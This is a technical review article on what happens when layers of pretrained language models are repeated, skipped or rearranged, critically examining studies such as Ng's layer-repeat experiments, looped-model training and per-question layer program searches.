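Swapping and shuffling layers run every layer once, but repeating a block runs some layers twice. Suppose the repeated block is layers 45 to 51 of an 80-layer model. On the second run, layer 45 receives the output of layer 51, although in training it only received the output of layer 44. This input comes from seven layers deeper than usual and already contains layer 45's update from the first run.

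Skipping the block is an easier test than repeating it. If the model skips the same seven layers, layer 52 receives the output of layer 44, which contains only updates that are normally part of layer 52's input. Repeating the block gives two layers an unfamiliar input. Layer 45 receives the output of layer 51 at the start of the second pass, and layer 52 then receives a state that the block has updated twice.

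Let $u(x)$ be what the whole block adds to a state $x$. The next layer normally receives $x + u(x)$. After a skip it receives $x$, and after a repeat it receives

$$x + u(x) + u(x + u(x))$$

If a block adds $u(x)$ to its input $x$, skipping it causes an error of $-u(x)$, and repeating it causes an error of $u(x + u(x))$. If the block adds the same vector both times, these errors are equal and opposite, so a repeat should do about as much damage as a skip. Short updates could make both nearly harmless, but they can't explain an improvement. A repeat that improves a model is therefore stronger evidence that layers can use a state from deeper in the model than a harmless skip is.

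### From a merged model to a search over blocks

The idea came from Goliath-120b, a model that Hugging Face user alpindale built in 2023 from Xwin and Euryale, two fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 70B. According to its model card, *goliath 120b*, the merged model runs Xwin's first 16 layers, goes back to layer 8 and continues with Euryale's layers, then goes back to layer 17 of Xwin, and so on. It has 137 layers. Of the 80 original positions, 57 appear twice, once from each model, and eight layers receive a state from seven or eight layers deeper than usual.

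Goliath doesn't repeat layers exactly, because the second copy of each layer has weights from a different fine-tuned model. Its model card also has no benchmark results, only a promise of them. But Goliath worked at all after eight such jumps, and that prompted David Noel Ng to search systematically for useful repeats.

In *LLM Neuroanatomy*, Ng (2026) used Qwen2-72B, which has 80 layers. Repeating each possible contiguous block of layers gives 3,240 variants, or 3,241 with the unaltered model. Ng scored them on two small sets of questions, one on hard arithmetic and one on judging people's emotions. The chosen variant runs layers 45 to 51 twice, for 87 layers in total.

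In mid-2024 this model reached first place on Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, although Ng hadn't changed any weights. Its average over six benchmarks rose by 2.61%. Its score rose by 17.72% on MuSR, which requires several deductions from a long story, and by 8.16% on MATH, a set of contest problems. Its score on IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions, fell by 2.05%. These are relative changes, not percentage points, so the same gain in points looks larger where the starting score was low.

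Ng didn't use the leaderboard's questions to choose the block, so the rise in scores can't come from tuning the choice to those benchmarks. But the result covers only one block in one model, and it can't show how much of the difference between benchmarks is noise.

### One repeated layer in Qwen3.5-27B

Repeating a single layer almost never helped in Qwen2-72B. Ng concluded that the middle layers form circuits, groups of several layers that have to run as a whole. In *LLM Neuroanatomy II* (2026), Ng repeated the search in Qwen3.5-27B, a newer model with 64 layers.

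Ng also tested combinations of blocks, ran individual layers up to eight times, and used a fast statistical model to rank two million further arrangements. All of this relied on 16 arithmetic questions and 16 emotional scenarios. Ng then retested the best 397 arrangements on 120 arithmetic questions and 139 scenarios. The four with the best trade-off between score and added layers each repeated a single contiguous block. The table shows their gains over the unaltered model, on scales from 0 to 1.

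| Layers run twice | Layers added | Arithmetic | Emotional judgment | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33 | 1 | +0.018 | +0.095 | +0.112 |
| 31 to 33 | 3 | +0.021 | +0.097 | +0.118 |
| 30 to 34 | 5 | +0.028 | +0.098 | +0.126 |
| 26 to 33 | 8 | +0.028 | +0.101 | +0.129 |

Repeating layer 33 alone provides 87% of the gain from repeating the eight-layer block. *LLM Neuroanatomy II* presents this as a prediction of the circuit hypothesis, with a core unit somewhere around layers 30 to 34. That is hard to accept, because if a circuit only works when all its layers run, repeating one of them should achieve little. The result fits better with the explanation that layer 33's update is too weak for these particular tests, so applying the layer twice helps.

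The size of the gain is also uncertain. When Ng repeated single layers on the 16 scenarios, the best gain in emotional judgment was 0.013, for layer 27. Layer 33 was also tested, so it gained at most 0.013 there, compared with 0.095 on the larger set. Noise in the small set or an inconsistent score for the unaltered model could explain the gap. An inconsistent baseline would also explain why the four winning blocks, which range from one to eight layers, have such similar gains in emotional judgment. Ng picked these four from 397 candidates using the same questions that produced their final scores, so those scores are probably somewhat too high.

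Repeating more layers brought little further gain. On the small question sets, the best single block added 11 layers and gained 0.210, while the best combination of four blocks added 31 layers and gained 0.240 in total. When a Hacker News reader asked about adding two copies of the same block instead of one, Ng replied that this doesn't help, and called it somewhat surprising.

### The same sentences in English and Chinese

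Ng explains why some repeats help by dividing the model into three phases. Early layers convert text into a form that doesn't depend on language or format, middle layers reason in that form, and late layers convert it back. Evan Maunder, a reader of the first post, had found support for this by giving a model the same sentence in English, Mandarin and Base64, a code that writes data as letters and digits. The model's internal states for the three versions became nearly identical in the middle layers and separated again at the end.

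Ng's own test used four inputs to Qwen3.5-27B: a statement about photosynthesis and a line of poetry about the moon, each in English and in Chinese. At every layer, Ng pooled each input's token states into one vector and compared all six pairs. The average cosine similarities were:

| Pairs | Language | Content | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translations | Different | Same | 0.920 |
| Fact and poem in one language | Same | Different | 0.882 |
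| Fact and poem across languages | Different | Different | 0.835 |

Changing the content therefore moved the states further than changing the language. This is suggestive, but four sentences is a very small sample. The statement and the poem differ in style as well as subject, so a sentence and its translation might have similar states because both are poetic or both are factual.

Ng also subtracted the mean of the four vectors at each layer to remove the large component shared by all the states. In the middle layers, the translations then had the highest similarities, while the fact and poem in the same language had negative ones. Ng takes the negative values as a sign that the model actively separates content from language.

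They are partly built into the method. Four centred vectors sum to zero. If each has length 1, the squared length of their sum is 4 plus twice the sum of the six pairwise similarities, so

$$4 + 2\sum_{i<j}\cos\theta_{ij} = 0$$

The six similarities must add up to −2, an average of −1/3. If the two translation pairs each have a similarity of 0.5, the other four pairs must average −0.75 in any model. The ranking of the pairs can still be informative, but the minus signs are not. Subtracting a mean taken from many unrelated sentences would avoid the problem.

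The test also doesn't show whether different layers share a space, because it only compares states at the same layer. If each layer rotated its states in its own way, the similarities in the test would stay the same, but layer 45 couldn't use the output of layer 51. Ng argues that layers working in a format-independent space have inputs and outputs similar enough for a later layer's output to be fed back into an earlier layer. But language independence at each layer doesn't imply that directions keep their meaning from one layer to the next.

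### Plain repeats usually hurt

Other attempts to repeat layers in frozen models have mostly failed, as Sun and colleagues found with Llama 2 7B. *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers* (2026) reports results for every possible block of layers in Gemma2-2B, each run three times. Every variant scored below the intact model's 68.75% on WinoGrande, and some fell almost to chance. In *There Is No Free Loop*, Sukthanker and Cameron (2026) ran seven middle layers of Qwen3-8B twice, which lowered accuracy on MATH-500, a set of contest problems, from 76.3% to 54.0%.

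Searching many blocks can't be the only reason for Ng's success, since the Gemma2-2B test also tried every block. The model's depth may matter more. Seven layers are 9% of Qwen2-72B but 19% of Qwen3-8B, which has 36. Liu and colleagues found that each middle layer turns the state less in deeper models, so repeating the same number of layers should move the state less far from the states later layers normally receive. The tests also differ, and none of these studies compared plain repeats across model sizes under the same conditions.

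Smaller steps make repeats much safer. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Looped Transformers*, let a block run several times but reduce what it adds each time. With two runs, the model adds half the block's update, runs the block again on the new state, and adds half of that update:

$$x' = x + \tfrac{1}{2}u(x), \qquad x'' = x' + \tfrac{1}{2}u(x')$$

The final state differs from the usual $x + u(x)$ by $\tfrac{1}{2}(u(x') - u(x))$, so the two are equal if the block adds the same vector both times. Suppose instead that adding the full update $u(x)$ to the block's input would change the next update by half the length of $u(x)$. For small changes, the damped repeat then moves the final state away from $x + u(x)$ by about an eighth of the length of $u(x)$, while a plain repeat moves it by at least half the length of $u(x)$.

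Chen and colleagues justify this with numerical analysis. They treat the block as one large step along a continuous path and argue that several small steps follow the path more accurately. But training fitted the later layers to the large step, so a more accurate path needn't lead to a better answer. In their own small demonstration network, for example, the error rose from 0.015 when the network was intact to 0.36 with two damped steps and 2.88 with two full ones.

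The method produced modest gains in language models. Across 45 combinations of model and benchmark, 27 improved by more than 0.3 percentage points, 12 changed by less than that, and six got worse. The largest gain was 2.64 points, for Qwen3-4B-Instruct on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Results also depended on the length of the block. In Qwen3-1.7B-Base, average accuracy over 16 tasks changed by +0.18 points with one repeated layer, +0.55 with four, −0.82 with six and −0.63 with twelve. Repeating all 28 layers lowered it by 27.73 points. Most of these differences are too small to rank the block lengths, but the large drop with all 28 layers shows that the first layers can't run on the output of the final layer, even with damped steps.

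In mixture-of-experts models, each layer chooses a few of its many feed-forward parts for each token. On a second run the state is slightly different, so the layers choose different parts. Chen and colleagues think this explains the poor results of repeating whole blocks. Keeping each layer's choice fixed and running the layer several times before moving to the next mostly worked better. In one such model, Moonlight, this turned a loss of 1.45 points on ARC into a gain of 0.51.

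### Growing a model by copying its middle

Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2026), in *From Growing to Looping*, found that depth-grown models do benefit from plain repeats. A depth-grown model starts training with few layers. At intervals, the researchers insert copies of its middle layers, which then train separately and become different. The finished model has the same structure as an ordinary one.

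The main comparison used models with 1.7 billion parameters and 24 layers. Two were depth-grown, using slightly different methods called MIDAS and LIDAS, and the baseline was an ordinary model. The tests were simple reasoning tasks with five worked examples each. In one task, the prompt repeats part of a list of words, and the model must give the next word. In another, the prompt contains assignments such as a=3, b=8, c=a, d=b, and the model must give the value of c.

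Running four middle layers again, without further training, as much as doubled the grown models' accuracy on a word-copying task. One extra run brought most of the improvement, two usually gave the highest accuracy, and further runs often lowered it. The baseline rarely improved. This doubling was the largest gain, and some of the other tasks showed smaller effects.

The difference is probably due to how the grown models were trained. Right after each copying step, a block runs on the output of an identical block, just as it does when a block is repeated, and training continues from there. The middle layers of a grown model, unlike those of an ordinary model, have therefore been trained on states that a near-copy of themselves has already updated.

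Kapl and colleagues also trained looped models, which reuse the same layers throughout training. One had only four distinct layers, run six times. Another had four ordinary layers at each end and four middle layers run four times. Swapping a single layer in the middle harmed the first model far more than the baseline, while the second was about as robust as the baseline and the grown model. The sensitivity to layer order therefore arises when the loop also has to do the work of the outer layers, not from looped training by itself.

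The fully looped model is a counterexample to using tolerance of swaps to measure how much layers share a space. Its four layers read states from all depths with the same weights, so training pushes it towards a shared space more strongly than any other model in the comparison. Yet it was the least tolerant of a change in layer order. Similarly, the toy model's layers A and B share a space completely but can't be swapped.

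### What training with a loop adds

Models trained to loop from the start can use many more repeats. In *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) trained a 3.5-billion-parameter model with a repeatable block on 800 billion tokens. Running the block more often improved its results on reasoning tests, up to a computational load equivalent to that of a 50-billion-parameter model. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) introduced Ouro, a family of models trained on 7.7 trillion tokens. The versions with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters run their layers four times and match models with up to 12 billion parameters on many benchmarks.

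Depth gained by looping follows the same kind of rule as ordinary depth. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) reports results for four layers looped up to 12 times. If $D$ is the total number of layer runs, accuracy was roughly

$$\alpha \log D + \beta$$

for looped and ordinary models alike, with different constants. Each doubling of depth therefore adds about the same number of points. On simple reasoning tasks, the increase per doubling was 1.19 times as large for looping as for adding new layers.

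Training on that scale is expensive, so several groups convert existing models instead. McLeish and colleagues developed a widely used method in *Teaching Pretrained Language Models to Think Deeper with Retrofitted Recurrence* (2025). As *Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling* (2026) explains, the method divides a model into a first part that runs once, a middle block that repeats, and a last part that runs once. The number of repeats varies randomly during training, which prevents the block from fitting one position in the loop, and the loss depends only on the prediction after the final repeat. *Learning from Recurrence* (2026) applies a similar conversion to OLMo-2 1B, with an average of 4, 8 or 32 repeats.

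The conversion in *Closing the Loop* (2026) shows what goes wrong at the point where the model loops back. It runs the entire stack of Qwen3-1.7B-Base three times, so the first layer receives the output of the last. After continued training, the second and third runs still predicted text slightly worse than the first, by about 0.01 and 0.02 nats (the unit of loss when logarithms are natural). The solution was to mix the original token vector $e$ back into the state $h$ before each new run:

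$$z = w e + (1 - w) h$$

$w$ is a single trained number that starts at 0.97 or 0.99. The later runs then finished about 0.02 nats better than the first. The first layer normally takes only token vectors as input, so it evidently needs an input that still resembles a token vector. This agrees with the evidence from frozen models that the outer layers don't share the middle layers' space.

*UpLoop* (2026) avoids long jumps by repeating each layer on its own before the next one runs, during continued training. On the second run, a layer's input comes from only one layer deeper than usual, which limits the mismatch.

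A looped layer can also learn to do the next step of a task on each run. *Retrofitting Recurrent Depth into a Pretrained Language Model* (Shapiro, 2026) added a trainable loop to Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct and at first supervised the intermediate steps as well as the answers. The model learned to carry out one step per run and continued to do so when only the final answer was supervised. It kept at least 70% accuracy on problems of up to 18 steps, about 1.5 times the depth it had been trained on. Training 6 million added parameters gave 83.8% accuracy overall, and retraining the whole block's 180 million gave 84.0%, so the frozen layers needed only a small correction to become useful in a loop.

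A converted model has had extra training as well as extra passes through some layers, so comparing it with the original can't show which helped. Sukthanker and Cameron therefore compared each looped model with an unlooped version trained on the same data for the same number of steps. They repeated six of the 24 layers in Qwen3.5-0.8B and eight of the 32 in the two larger models, then averaged accuracy on GSM8K and MATH-500.

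| Model | Unlooped twin | Looped |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 44.2% | 48.3% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 82.7% | 82.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.5% | 85.9% |

Only the smallest model gained, and part of its gain came from finishing answers that would otherwise have run into the length limit. When a simple rule made both versions stop reasoning before the limit, the looped version still scored higher, 57.3% to 54.8%, with equal compute. The larger models had room to improve on harder tests, but longer training with a loop didn't raise their scores.

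For Qwen3-8B, a damped loop raised GSM8K accuracy from 88.7% to 92.0% before any training. After training on 33 million tokens, the looped model was within one point of the same model trained without the loop. Training without the loop therefore achieved much of the same gain.

Kapl and colleagues separated the two effects in a similar way. In the last phase of training, they gave their ordinary 24-layer model more and better math data, which raised its GSM8K score from 2.35% to 10.61%. Also running layers 8 to 11 one extra time during that phase raised it to 12.59%. For the depth-grown LIDAS model, whose middle layers began as copies, the data raised the score from 5.61% to 13.34%, and adding the loop raised it to 17.36%. The loop therefore added about 2 percentage points to the ordinary model's score and about 4 to the LIDAS model's.

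How much training a looped model needs depends on what it is compared with. Sukthanker and Cameron continued the pretraining of the 0.8B and 4B models and tracked their loss on new text. Within 25 to 50 million tokens, the loss was lower after the second run of the block than after the first. The looped model overtook its twin after about 500 million tokens, but it did not catch up within the experiment's 5.2 billion tokens with a twin that had received the same amount of training computation. Earlier conversions that reported clear benefits used tens of billions of tokens.

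Models learn to use a second run so quickly that the middle layers seem to need only a modest adjustment to read states from deeper in the model. This speed doesn't show that the layers could read those states before the adjustment, and the failures of plain repeats in frozen models suggest that most of them could do so only partly.

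## Choosing which layers to skip or repeat for each question

Ng repeated the same layers for every question, but in most other frozen models a plain repeat lowers accuracy. A repeat that lowers average accuracy might still fix particular questions, so Li, Li and Zhou (2025), in *Skip a Layer or Loop it?*, searched for a separate arrangement of layers for each question. They developed the idea further under the name PoLar (program-of-layers). Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Skip a Layer or Loop It?*, also trained a small network to pick the arrangement without a search.

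### Layers as a library of functions

A programmer can call the functions in a library in any order and as often as needed. Li and colleagues treat the layers of a frozen model in the same way. If the model has $D$ layers, numbered from 0, a program is a list of layers to run:

$$\pi = (i_1, i_2, \dots, i_K)$$

A program is a list of layers to run in order, and the standard program for a model with $D$ layers is $(0, 1, \dots, D-1)$. A program is valid for a question if the model gives the right answer when it runs that program. There are far too many possible programs to try, so the search builds them by skipping or repeating blocks of up to four neighbouring layers. The layers otherwise stay in their trained order, so the results provide little evidence about swapping layers.

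Westerhoff and colleagues, who later reproduced the work, illustrate the search with a seven-layer model. One edit skips layer 5 and another runs layers 2 and 3 twice. Together they give the program (0, 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 4, 6).

- Layers 0 to 3 run as usual.
- Layer 2 runs again, this time on the output of layer 3 instead of layer 1, and layer 3 follows it.
- Layer 4 receives a state that layers 2 and 3 have each updated twice.
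- Layer 6 receives the output of layer 4, without an update from layer 5.

The program earns a reward of 1 if the model's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

To decide what to try next, Li and colleagues use Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from game-playing programs. The search starts from the standard order and adds edits step by step, so the programs form a tree. Each program gets a score:

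$$\frac{R}{v} + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln V}{v}} - \lambda\frac{|\pi|}{D}$$

$R$ is the total reward from trials of the program and of others built from it, $v$ is the number of those trials, $V$ is the number of trials in the whole search, and $|\pi|$ is the number of layer runs. The first term raises the score for branches that have produced right answers, the second raises it for branches with few trials, and the third lowers it for long programs. In the 2025 version, $\lambda$ is 5, so each extra layer run lowers the score by 0.14 in a 36-layer model.

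The 2026 study tested four models on math problems at five levels of difficulty. The models had to answer without first writing out their reasoning. The table shows the share of problems that Qwen3-8B solved with its layers in the standard order, and the share for which the search found a valid program.

| Level | Standard order | Skips only | Repeats only | Skips and repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
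| 1 (easiest) | 42.3% | 67.1% | 70.3% | 92.4% |
| 2 | 29.9% | 52.6% | 58.3% | 83.5% |
| 3 | 19.5% | 36.9% | 41.9% | 68.3% |
| 4 | 10.9% | 24.9% | 30.2% | 55.6% |
| 5 (hardest) | 8.6% | 18.7% | 22.5% | 44.2% |

A valid program with fewer layer runs than the standard order existed for 71.9% of the questions that the models already answered correctly and 34.0% of those they had answered incorrectly. Li and colleagues conclude that the standard order often does more computation than a question needs.

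### A search that knows the answer

The search uses the right answer to decide whether to reward a program. The last column therefore gives the share of questions that at least one of many attempts got right. A person with a new question, whose answer isn't known, couldn't tell which attempt to trust.

Trying many altered programs on each question can produce high accuracy by chance. If each program had an independent 5% chance of being right, the probability that at least one of 50 would be right is $1 - 0.95^{50}$, or 92%. On a question with four options, ten independent random guesses would include the right answer 94% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, since similar programs tend to give similar answers, but the search makes 100 or 200 of them.

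In the 2025 preprint, Li and colleagues report that six models scored between 24.8% and 76.0% on the easier part of ARC with their layers in the standard order, and that all six scored 95.8% after the search. On the harder part, the scores after the search were even higher, at 97.4% to 98.2%. The search probably kept changing each model's answer until it was correct. If it had instead drawn on what each model had already learned, a model that started near chance shouldn't have reached the same score as one that started at 76%.

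Westerhoff and colleagues tested this by searching for programs for Qwen3-8B on MMLU-Pro, whose questions have up to ten options, and then shuffling the options without changing their content. With the layers in their standard order, the model's accuracy stayed at about 42% after the shuffle. On the 6,866 questions that the model had got wrong but an altered program had got right, the programs' accuracy fell from 94.2% to 17.7%. The unaltered model would have done about as well, because shuffling turned 21.3% of its wrong answers into right ones.

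Some of the skips in a related experiment show how this happens:

| Layers skipped | Accuracy | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.9% | A (31% of questions) |
| 20 to 23 | 13.1% | C (76%) |
| 24 to 27 | 17.5% | F (59%) |
| 28 to 31 | 27.2% | A (74%) |
| 32 to 35 | 43.5% | A (31%) |

Skipping layers 20 to 23 makes the model answer C most of the time, so a search will usually count this as a valid program for a question whose answer is C. At least one of these five programs was right on 62.5% of the questions, compared with 62.8% for the standard order plus four constant answers (A, B, C and D).

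The shuffle also weakens the claim that many correct answers need fewer layers. For each question Qwen3-8B already answered correctly, Westerhoff and colleagues tested the shortest valid altered program. The accuracy of these programs fell from 96.8% to 36.6% after the shuffle, while the standard layer order kept 70.1% of its right answers. Lucky guesses are less likely on open-ended math problems than on multiple-choice questions, so the result doesn't carry over directly to the 71.9%. But Li and colleagues did not check whether a program that solved a math problem would still solve it if the wording or the numbers changed.

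Some valid programs survive a stricter test. *Dynamic Routing as a New Dimension for Test-Time Versatility of LLMs* (Štefánik, Kadlčík and colleagues, 2026) used ARC-AGI, a set of coloured-grid puzzles unrelated to ARC. Of 333 programs that the search had classified as valid, 119 still gave the right answer under three new orders of the options. Only 7 of 524 rejected programs passed the same test. The search's successes are therefore not all luck, although about two thirds of them disappeared under the new orders.

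### Reproducing the search on six models

Westerhoff and colleagues reran the math experiments with their own version of the search and six models of 3 to 32 billion parameters. Several of the original findings held. Repeating layers helped more than skipping them, and allowing both helped most. In five of the six models, most solved questions had a valid program shorter than the standard order. Harder questions also needed repeats more often in five models.

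The advantage of combining skips and repeats is close to guaranteed. A question counts as solved if any program works, so allowing more kinds of program can't lower the count. The share of edited segments in valid programs that contained a single layer depended on the search method. Li and colleagues had reported 57.7%. Their released search code gave 70% to 81%, but the new search gave only 21% to 46%. The original code probably finds so many short segments because it allows edits of several layers only at the start of the tree, so their frequency can't be taken as a property of the models.

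The baseline in the original experiments was also lower than it needed to be. The prompt's instruction to put the answer in a box used the word ANSWER as a placeholder, which Qwen3-8B often copied instead of giving an answer. Adding one worked example, "What is 1+1?", raised its accuracy on the easiest level from 42.8% to 65.8%, with every layer running once in the standard order. That 23-point increase is almost half of the 50-point gain reported for the search.

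### Predicting a program without a search

Li and colleagues meant the search as a diagnostic tool, not as a practical way to answer questions. They also used the programs it found to train a predictor with about 2.1 million parameters. A separate, frozen text model encodes the question, and the predictor estimates for each layer whether a new segment starts there and whether to skip, keep or repeat that segment. The predictor isn't given the answer, so its results are a fairer test of useful flexibility. Li and colleagues report that it raised Qwen3-8B's score from 30.6% to 42.7% on the second level of the math problems.

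Westerhoff and colleagues couldn't reproduce that gain. Using the original prompt, search and type of predictor, they gained at most 1.3 points on the same level. They also tried a fixed program, chosen on separate validation questions and applied to every test question at a given level. The table shows the changes in percentage points on the easiest level, over three runs of the search.

| Model and prompt | Standard order | Change with predictor | Change with fixed program |
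|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, original | 42.8% | −6.9 to +1.6 | +6.7 to +9.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, with example | 65.8% | −15.9 to −1.1 | −4.6 to −1.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, original | 0.9% | +1.1 to +7.4 | +34.3 to +43.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, with example | 54.2% | −3.9 to −2.1 | −3.7 to −2.3 |

The gains came entirely from questions on which the standard layer order gave no usable answer. Qwen2.5-3B tended to start reasoning and reach the 50-token limit before giving a boxed answer, and the altered programs made it answer first. Neither the predictor nor the fixed program helped on questions where the standard order gave a usable answer. When the prompt included the worked example, there were no missing answers left to fix, and both made results worse.

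Qwen3-32B had the same problem even with the example. A fixed program raised its accuracy on the hardest level from 5.6% to 12.6%, because the model was more likely to finish within 50 tokens. With a limit of 1,024 tokens and no change to its layers, it reached 37.0%.

When Westerhoff and colleagues trained the predictor on programs from their own search, its top choice was the standard order for every question. Between 80% and 90% of its training labels were "keep", because even a valid program leaves most layers unchanged. The valid edits were spread over many different layers, so "keep" was the safest guess for each one. Changes to the training method either did not fix this or made the predictor choose worse programs.

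Li and colleagues also report gains for Llama 3.2 3B and a small mixture-of-experts model, neither of which had the formatting problem. The reproduction found no such gains, and its authors don't know why.

### A small menu of fragile programs

Some programs worked for many different questions. For each model and level, Westerhoff and colleagues took the 100 programs that had solved the most questions. At least one of them was right on 72% of questions on average, compared with 28% for the standard layer order. The figure was 71% when they chose the programs on one set of questions and tested them on another.

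With 100 attempts per question, luck can again produce right answers, so a fairer comparison gives the unaltered model several attempts too. At least one of the five best programs was right on 43% of new questions, compared with 37% for five randomly sampled answers from the unaltered model. Rearranging layers therefore produces a somewhat more useful variety of answers than random sampling. Apart from the programs that repaired Qwen3-32B's unfinished answers, no single program solved clearly more questions than the standard layer order.

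The programs also corrected wrong answers more often when they were related to the right one, for example close in size or off only by a sign. Westerhoff and colleagues had another language model judge which errors were related, and the search corrected 63.7% of those and 40.6% of the rest. They think this suggests that programs make small adjustments to answers the model has nearly reached. Random disturbances would also change an answer to a nearby number more often than to a distant one, so the difference doesn't show that the model reasoned better.

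Westerhoff and colleagues tested how fragile the corrections were by taking programs in which at least two edits had fixed a wrong answer and undoing one edit at a time. The answer became wrong again in 45% to 67% of cases, depending on the model, and this share hardly varied with the difficulty of the question. In these cases, one edit alone evidently isn't enough to fix the answer. The edits may really depend on each other, or the right answer may have been a chance result of the exact combination.

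If every program had an independent 5% chance of success, undoing an edit would break the correction 95% of the time, which is more often than the test found. But the test covered only reduced programs that the search had tried, and the search spends more time on branches that have already succeeded. This probably makes the corrections look sturdier than they are.

### Skipping and repeating every block of Qwen3-8B

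Before the reproduction, Westerhoff and colleagues had tested skipping and repeating every contiguous block of layers in Qwen3-8B on questions from six MMLU-Pro subjects. They applied each change to every question, so it matters much less if a program happens to produce the right answer to one of them.

They also compared the model's states at different depths by converting each state into next-token probabilities and measuring the KL divergence between them in both directions, rather than using cosine similarity. They found a sharp boundary near layer 6 and very similar states after about layer 25. The accuracy scores showed the same boundaries. Accuracy collapsed when they skipped or repeated a block that included layers from both sides of layer 6, but skipping layers within the group after about layer 25 did little harm. Repeating layers 18 to 22 raised accuracy.

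The numbering is slightly ambiguous. The model's 36 layers run from 0 to 35, but the comparison covers 37 states because it includes the token vectors before layer 0. If those vectors are state 0, then state 6 is the input to layer 6, and the boundary lies just before that layer. The sweep defines each block by its first layer and an end point outside the block, but elsewhere the study includes the last number in a range, so the repeated block probably contains five layers rather than four.

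The improvement from layers 18 to 22 is the best of 666 possible blocks, so part of it may be luck. The late boundary is also less clear than the early one. In the table of skips above, leaving out layers 32 to 35 barely changed accuracy, but leaving out layers 28 to 31 lowered it from 43.9% to 27.2%. Both blocks are in the late group, where skipping is supposed to be roughly neutral. Garcia's least harmful swaps in the same model, between layers 15 and 30, also span the boundary at 25.

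The math searches give the boundaries some independent support. The 25 most successful programs for Qwen3-8B on the second level each edited one contiguous block, and the edits tended to fall outside the layers around 6 and 25. In all six models, valid programs almost never skipped the earliest layers. In 2025, Li and colleagues had seen the same in Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters.

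### Choosing a program from a few examples

Štefánik and colleagues looked for a way to choose programs that needs neither the answer to the question nor a trained predictor. They choose one program per task, based on a few solved examples of that task. For a program $\pi$, the score is the average probability it gives to the right answers $y_i$ of the $n$ examples:

$$R(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_\pi(y_i)$$

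One experiment used ten examples for each of 49 MMLU subjects and tested seven models with 7 to 31 billion parameters. The chosen layer sequences beat the standard order in two models and did worse in the other five. Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 74.7% to 61.4%. For both Gemma 4 models, the search found nothing better than the standard order in any subject.

They then added a safeguard that accepts the program's answer only if the model is sufficiently more confident in it than in its standard answer. Average accuracy rose by 1.4 points, and no model lost more than 0.1 points. Nearly three quarters of the total gain came from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, by far the weakest model when it had to answer immediately, which rose from 24.2% to 30.9%.

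Štefánik and colleagues also reproduced three earlier predictors. PoLar's predictor matched the standard order's average of 66.0% because it learned to keep that order. Dr.LLM, which decides separately for each layer, averaged 62.3%, and MindSkip, which skips only attention parts, averaged 44.5%. The PoLar test used less search data than the original, but two research groups with different data found that its predictor tends to choose the standard order.

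The largest gains came on ARC-AGI. Each puzzle includes two or three solved examples, which Štefánik and colleagues used to choose a program for that puzzle. An answer counted only if the model picked the correct grid under all three orders of the options. The DeepSeek model's accuracy rose from 27.1% to 42.9% on 177 new puzzles, and to 54.0% with voting across 15 programs. This is the best evidence so far that rearranging frozen layers can help on new questions, because the method doesn't use their answers and a model can't pass the test by favoring one letter.

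However, choosing a separate program for each puzzle may have contributed little. According to an appendix, repeating layers 15 to 18 on every puzzle gave 44.6%, slightly more than the individually chosen programs, and only the vote did clearly better. Qwen3-8B solved 73.3% of a nearly identical set with its layers in the standard order, but 69.9% with chosen programs.

The benefit also depended on the stage of training. A quarter of the way through OLMo-3 7B's pretraining, a vote over programs added 5.7 points on MMLU, and the gain stayed about the same until pretraining ended. It disappeared after the model was fine-tuned to follow instructions. Štefánik and colleagues argue that useful programs still exist after fine-tuning but are harder to select because the model is highly confident in its standard answers.

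The evidence is that some programs gave the right answer in two independent random draws. With the best such program for each question, OLMo-3 would gain at least 18 points at every stage. Requiring two correct answers removes much of the effect of chance, but it would not catch a program that always picks the option in the same position. Shuffling the options between draws would catch this.

### Which states the layers can use

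Repeating a block of up to four layers gives its first layer, when it runs again, a state from at most four layers deeper than usual. Skipping such a block gives the next layer a state from at most four layers earlier than usual. Most of these programs therefore test whether nearby layers share a space, not whether all the middle layers do.

A right answer doesn't show that the layers process such a state correctly, either. Skipping layers 20 to 23 of Qwen3-8B ruins the model's ability to choose between options, yet doing so produces many valid programs. The positions of the edits are more informative than the number of questions solved. A program that leaves the model unable to write a sensible answer will rarely solve an open-ended math problem, even by luck. Valid programs avoid skipping the first layers, and the surviving ARC-AGI programs never repeat the last two, which fits the division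 into outer and middle layers.

For each of 419 math problems, Štefánik and colleagues also compared the final states of two programs, one that gave the right answer and one that gave a wrong answer. Both programs repeated a block and had the same number of layer runs. In 69% of the pairs, the wrong program's final state pointed further away than the right program's from the states that the standard layer order normally produces. The programs did not clearly differ in how far the states' lengths departed from normal.

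They conclude that a program fails when it pushes the state out of the range that later layers can handle. This is plausible and agrees with the drift that Sun and colleagues saw when they repeated a middle layer of Llama 2. But the state was measured after the last layer, where it directly determines the answer, so an unusual state could be a result of the failure rather than its cause. Measuring the state right after the repeated block would help to distinguish the two.
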